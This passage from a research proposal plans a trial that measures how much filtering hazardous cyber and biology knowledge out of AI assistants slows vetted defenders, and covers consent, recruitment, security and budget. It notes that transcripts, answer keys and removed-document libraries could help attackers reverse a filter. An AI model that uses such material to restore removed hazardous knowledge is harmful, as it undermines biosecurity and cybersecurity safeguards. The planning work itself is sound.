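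It is hard to decide how much the consent form should say about how the assistants differ. If it explains that one model never learned about certain malware techniques, participants will test for the gap and weaken the blinding. If it says only that the assistants "differ in their training", someone who would object to a deliberately weakened tool can't make an informed choice. A reasonable compromise is to say that one assistant may lack some specialist knowledge, without naming the topics, and that either may give confident wrong answers. An ethics board should approve the wording. The warning may make people more careful than they would be at work, so every arm has to receive it.

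Participants also face a risk that continues after the trial. A vaccine researcher might accept a false statement about a virus from the filtered assistant and rely on it in her laboratory a month later. The organisers should therefore correct any dangerous errors with each participant as soon as she finishes her last task, and ask her to keep the corrections to herself until the others are done. They can give her the full answers and tell her which assistant she used when the trial ends. If she reports that she has already acted on something the assistant told her, an unblinded member of staff should immediately look up her arm and check the answer, even though this breaks the blinding for one person.

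For the same reason, the organisers shouldn't secretly give analysts a filtered assistant for live work. An analyst can consent to being misled during a staged break-in, but the patients of a hospital under attack haven't consented to the trial. Staged or closed cases avoid this problem but are somewhat less realistic.

Consent must also cover the monitoring. Detecting contamination may mean recording participants' screens, the websites they visit and every message they send to the assistant, and professionals may fear that a poor result will reach their employer. On the consent form, researchers should state who can see the recordings and promise that employers will not receive individual scores. Active Site told people that they could decline or withdraw without penalty or loss of pay for their time, but it excluded anyone who refused random assignment. A filtering trial needs both rules,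 since letting analysts insist on the unfiltered assistant would undo the randomization.

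## Who would take part, and what would it cost?

The crossover trial described earlier, in which 109 defenders each do eight tasks, would cost roughly $2.3 million, mostly for staff and specialists' time. Recruiting the defenders may be harder than raising the money, though AI companies have already vetted many defenders.

### Where to find vetted defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that give vetted professionals looser safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announces an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. The first, Defense Access, covers malware analysis and incident response and is open to individuals and organisations. Individual applicants describe their security work, show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic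 aims to decide within two days.

These checks establish identity better than skill. Anthropic asks only teams that apply for a higher tier for stronger evidence, such as security certifications, published research or a redacted test report. A trial could accept the same evidence and also give each applicant a short practice case to solve without AI.

The organisers should expect most people to say no. For the Amazon study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, the team invited over 7,000 people. More than 2,000 registered, and 527 ended up in the study, about 7.5% of those invited. At that rate, recruiting the 130 people needed to end up with 109 would take about 1,700 invitations. Working analysts have less free time than that study's novices, so this trial would probably need more.

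Biology is harder because the companies mostly vet institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security controls. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use its specialised biology model since September 2026. The best source of biology defenders may be the vetted partners in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, who build tools against biological threats. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme for life scientists that was only beginning to enrol people.

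A vaccine researcher would probably hear about the trial from the head of her laboratory, and might feel unable to refuse. Staff should sign up privately with the trial team, so that the head never learns who declined. Outbreak investigators at a small health department may not belong to any programme, so the organisers would have to reach them through professional associations.

### What if the volunteers are the most frustrated defenders?

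People who join these programmes are unlikely to be typical defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form is for people "experiencing cyber blocks" on work they believe is legitimate, so an analyst who is rarely blocked has little reason to fill it in.

Some volunteers may also want the trial to find a loss. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, June 2026) reported that dozens of prominent security leaders had warned that US government action against Anthropic could weaken American cyber defences. They objected to government restrictions, not data filtering, but someone angry about the restrictions may well be suspicious of filtering too.

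Random assignment keeps the comparison fair among volunteers, but it doesn't make them representative. Frustrated defenders probably work more often on restricted subjects, so asking only them how often core tasks come up would exaggerate the everyday loss. They may also depend more on their assistant and lose more when it lacks knowledge. But they have also practiced working around an unhelpful assistant, which could make their loss smaller.

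Suppose frustrated defenders lose 12 minutes on a core task and others lose 8. If frustrated defenders are 20% of all defenders but 60% of the volunteers, the trial measures an average loss of 10.4 minutes when the true average is 8.8. The organisers can correct this by asking volunteers how often safeguards blocked their work in the past month, then weighting the results to match defenders in general. They would need a separate survey to learn how often safeguards block defenders in general.

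Weighting makes the results less precise. In this example, the minority of volunteers who aren't frustrated would have to represent 80% of defenders, and 109 people would provide about as much information as 65 representative ones. It's better to recruit at least half of the participants outside the programmes, through employers and professional associations. Weighting can't show how people outside the programmes would have done if none of them take part.

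### Seniority, AI skill and training

The organisers should stratify the recruits, which means grouping them by seniority and AI skill and then randomizing within each group. Three levels of seniority and two of AI skill would make six groups of about 22 people. In a crossover trial, the random draw decides which assistant each person uses first and on which tasks. Without stratification, most of the senior analysts could by chance start with the filtered assistant.

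The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest measuring AI skill during recruitment, training everyone, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. One of them expects a person who has never used generative AI to gain little from it at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier AI experience changed how much AI helped their novices, but they could test this only on the cell culture task. A practical test would be more reliable than asking people to rate their own skill. For example, the organisers could show applicants a few of an assistant's answers and see whether they catch the wrong one.

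Active Site's four-hour course did not favour any company's model, and it included exercises on images, documents and invented answers. Even so, 40% of the people in the AI arm never uploaded an image. Defenders will need a similar introduction to the trial's interface, but the organisers should match the lesson on invented answers to what employers normally teach. If the course makes people better at catching false statements, the trial will measure a smaller loss than their untrained colleagues would suffer.

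### Employers, confidential data and ethics review

Most defenders will need their employer's agreement to be away from work. The agreement should settle who receives the payment, because some public bodies don't let staff accept outside money. It should also allow for emergencies. If an analyst has to leave halfway through a task to deal with a real attack, the organisers should give her a fresh task later, with the same assistant, and apply this rule in every arm.

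Participants should bring no confidential data, and they won't need any because the cases are staged. The trial laptops can also block uploads and pasting from outside, to keep a client's records or an unpublished virus sequence out of the logs.

Running the trial through participants' own programme accounts would cause further problems. By default, Anthropic permits members to work only on their own organisation's systems, and it normally requires them to let it retain their data. A developer could therefore read the transcripts of a trial of its own models while the trial was running. The organisers should host the models themselves or sign an agreement that bars the developer from reading them until the analysis is finished.

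A filtering trial needs both an ethics review and a security review. An institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, approved the Active Site protocol and every amendment. In a trial of defenders, such a board would closely examine whether employers were pressuring them to take part. These boards don't usually have the expertise to judge whether a result would help attackers. Active Site also had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing.

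### Keeping the models and transcripts secure

The security the trial needs depends on which unfiltered model it uses. The one from *Deep Ignorance* is weak and already public, so guarding it would achieve nothing. A professional-quality model trained on the hazardous documents, with its safeguards loosened, would be worth stealing and would need protection.

Such a model should stay on a guarded server that participants can reach only from the trial's laptops. Anthropic's requirements for its higher tiers are a good minimum: phishing-resistant logins, devices the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also requires stronger account security from individuals who use its most permissive models. Staff should also read the logs every day for questions unrelated to the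 tasks.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a finished product, such as a software patch, and can't give the model instructions. Most of a filtering trial can't work this way, because it tests users' conversations with the model. But an analyst can check an agent's finished report without instructing the model, so organisers without a secure site could start with tasks of that kind.

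The transcripts and the answer key need protection too. Comparing two assistants' answers to the same core question shows what the filter removed, and the answer key contains the missing facts. An attacker could use them to decide which texts to feed back into a filtered model. The library of removed documents for the third arm is even more dangerous, because O'Brien and colleagues consider obtaining suitable text the hard part of reversing a filter.

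The organisers should therefore encrypt these materials, store them separately from participants' names, and let each grader see only the tasks she grades. They can publish the scores for every band and the full text of the unrelated tasks. For the core tasks, a vetted outsider could check the answer keys and rerun the analysis on the complete data.

### What the Active Site trial cost

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti of METR, one of its senior authors. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. They attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, so each hour of observed work cost about $84, including overheads. The trial also took four people's full attention for more than a year, because they had to design and test laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants.

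Righetti argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who are good at operations. He notes that well-known biology benchmarks cost similar amounts, an estimated $0.4 million for one and $2.9 million for another. His post reflects one team's experience and also advertises jobs at Active Site, but his claim about staff is believable because a benchmark doesn't depend on 153 people coming to a laboratory five days a week. He expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder to run.

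### A worked budget

If 109 experts each do eight two-hour tasks, they work 1,744 hours in total. METR paid software developers $150 an hour in its first trial and $50 in its second, when it had trouble recruiting. The experts' time would cost about $262,000 at $150 an hour, $87,000 at $50, and $523,000 at $300, which some senior specialists might expect.

Each participant would spend 16 hours on the tasks, four in training and one on questionnaires and corrections, for a total of 21 hours. The organisers would need enough money to pay all 130 recruits, because they can't know in advance who will drop out.

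| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 130 people for 21 hours at $150 an hour | $410,000 |
| Task writing | 32 tasks, 60 specialist hours each at $150 an hour | $288,000 |
| Grading | 1,040 reports, two half-hour readings each and a third for one in five, at $150 an hour | $172,000 |
| Staff | Four people for 15 months at $200,000 a year each, overheads included | $1,000,000 |
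| Secure hosting and laptops | Lump sum | $150,000 |
| Ethics review, contracts and recruitment | Lump sum | $100,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the above | $212,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2.33 million** |

The team size and dropout rate come from Active Site and the hourly rate from METR. The other figures are rough guesses that a pilot should replace. The total rises to about $3.3 million if specialists cost $300 an hour and falls to about $1.7 million if they cost $50. The participants' time on the tasks is only 11% of the budget, so paying them less for it would save little. Each hour of observed work would cost about $1,300, roughly 16 times as much as in the Active Site trial, because the preparation is similar but each person works for two or three days instead of eight weeks.

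Grading could easily cost more. The Amazon study's paper lists expert grading as a significant cost. If each report were read at least four times for half an hour each, as in that study, grading would cost at least $312,000.

Writing more tasks is a good use of money when defenders are scarce. With 64 tasks instead of 32, the trial needs 73 people to finish instead of 109 for the same statistical power, and the organisers would need to recruit 43 fewer defenders. The additional tasks cost $288,000, but savings on pay and grading reduce the net increase to about $105,000.

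### The cost of a matched pair

The budget assumes that somebody supplies the two models. Training a pair as small as those in *Deep Ignorance* would be affordable, at about $80,000 before any failed runs or staff time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens needs about 2.3 × 10²² operations. That would take about 15,800 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chip rents for $2.50 an hour, each model would cost about $40,000.

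A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs about 185 times as much computing. At the same prices, it would cost around $7.3 million, and a filtered and unfiltered pair would cost $14.6 million, over six times as much as the rest of the trial. Few outside researchers could pay that. A developer that already trains a filtered model would have to pay only for the unfiltered one, and could avoid that expense too by confining the hazardous knowledge to a removable part of a single model.

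### A pilot, a mid-sized trial or a full one?

This table covers three sizes of trial, with the same prices, dropout rate and assumptions about variation for each. The pilot has two staff for nine months, and the full trial has eight for 18 months.

| | Pilot | Mid-sized | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who finish | 20 | 109 | 291 |
| People to recruit | 24 | 130 | 348 |
| Different tasks | 16 | 32 | 100 |
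| Cost without the models | $0.7 million | $2.3 million | $5.9 million |
| Smallest slowdown it would usually detect | 31% | 15% | 9% |
| Best use | Testing the tasks and estimating how much results vary | Finding out whether there is a serious loss | Showing that any slowdown is below 10% |

The pilot could miss a large loss, so a reassuring result from it would mean little. It would still be worth running first, because if the loss varies too much between tasks for 32 of them to be enough, the pilot could reveal this for $0.7 million instead of $2.3 million.

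The full trial's size assumes that filtering causes no slowdown, and supporting a claim about accuracy and completeness as well would require more people. At the Amazon study's response rate, recruiting even 348 people would take about 4,600 invitations, which could use up most of the willing defenders in one field. A mid-sized trial with 64 tasks seems the best choice after a successful pilot.

Cheaper studies could answer some questions. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release new tools in stages anyway, and could let researchers use those stages as an experiment. A developer giving trusted users a library of the removed documents could choose at random who gets it first. Nobody would be worse off than before, and participants would be doing their ordinary work. The study would show how much the library helps, but without answer keys it could measure speed more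 easily than accuracy.

### Will the models be out of date?

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and Righetti notes that four new leading models appeared during the Active Site trial. A filtering trial that takes 15 months might report on assistants that no one uses any more. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts says that a trial is harder to rerun on a newer model than a benchmark is, because researchers have to recruit new people.

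The objection is weaker for filtering than for most safety tests. A developer chooses its filter before training begins, so the organisers can find out what the filter removes and write the tasks while the models are in training. Seven groups of about 20 people, each working for three days, could then finish in seven weeks, and the versions need to stay frozen only for that long. The result would come too late to change that model's training data, but it could help the developer choose the filter for the next one.

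Righetti proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using their results to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. In a filtering study, the faster test would compare agents built on the filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose the filtered agent scores 20 points lower than the unfiltered one, and people using the filtered model score eight points lower than people using the unfiltered one. If a later pair of agents differs by 30 points, the developer might expect a 12-point gap between people using those models. The trials need repeating because one trial can't show whether the gap between people stays at 0.4 times the gap between agents as models improve, or whether that ratio differs between malware and vaccines.

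Two mid-sized trials a year would cost about $4.7 million if each started from scratch. Later trials should cost less, because reusing 24 of the 32 tasks would save about $240,000 and a permanent team would not have to learn the work again. The organisers would have to replace any task that had leaked or whose answer had become common knowledge. Several of Paskov and colleagues' experts favour shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of writing them.

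Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted assistant doesn't meet defenders' needs, its developer can give trusted users a library within weeks. For open-weight models, which a developer can't recall, it makes sense to filter first and measure the loss afterwards.

### Who should pay, and who decides what to publish?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the Active Site trial, along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. There is no sign that this affected the results, but a filtering trial should keep its funders off any board that authorises publication.

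Nearly everyone who could fund such a trial has an interest in the result. A developer that filters out hazardous knowledge would like the loss to be small, while a security vendor that sells less restricted models would like it to be large. Righetti suggests that AI companies pool their contributions, or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. No single contributor could easily control a pooled fund that included both developers and defenders' employers. A trial would cost little by the companies' standards. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, 15 times the cost of a mid-sized trial, although credits for using Claude can't pay for staff such as statisticians.

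Publication rights are harder to secure than money. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, three were not expected to be published, because of commercial or security concerns. One expert said that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but that researchers' chances of getting one depend on how much they need the developer. Researchers running these trials may need the developer a great deal, since a developer is the most likely source of a good matched pair.

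The organisers should sign a contract with the developer before they accept its models. The contract should let them publish the estimated loss whatever its size, and give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out hazardous details. A panel that includes no funders would then decide what to remove. It could withhold a task or an answer key, but not the size of the loss or its confidence interval. Registering the trial publicly before it starts would let outsiders notice if the results never appeared.
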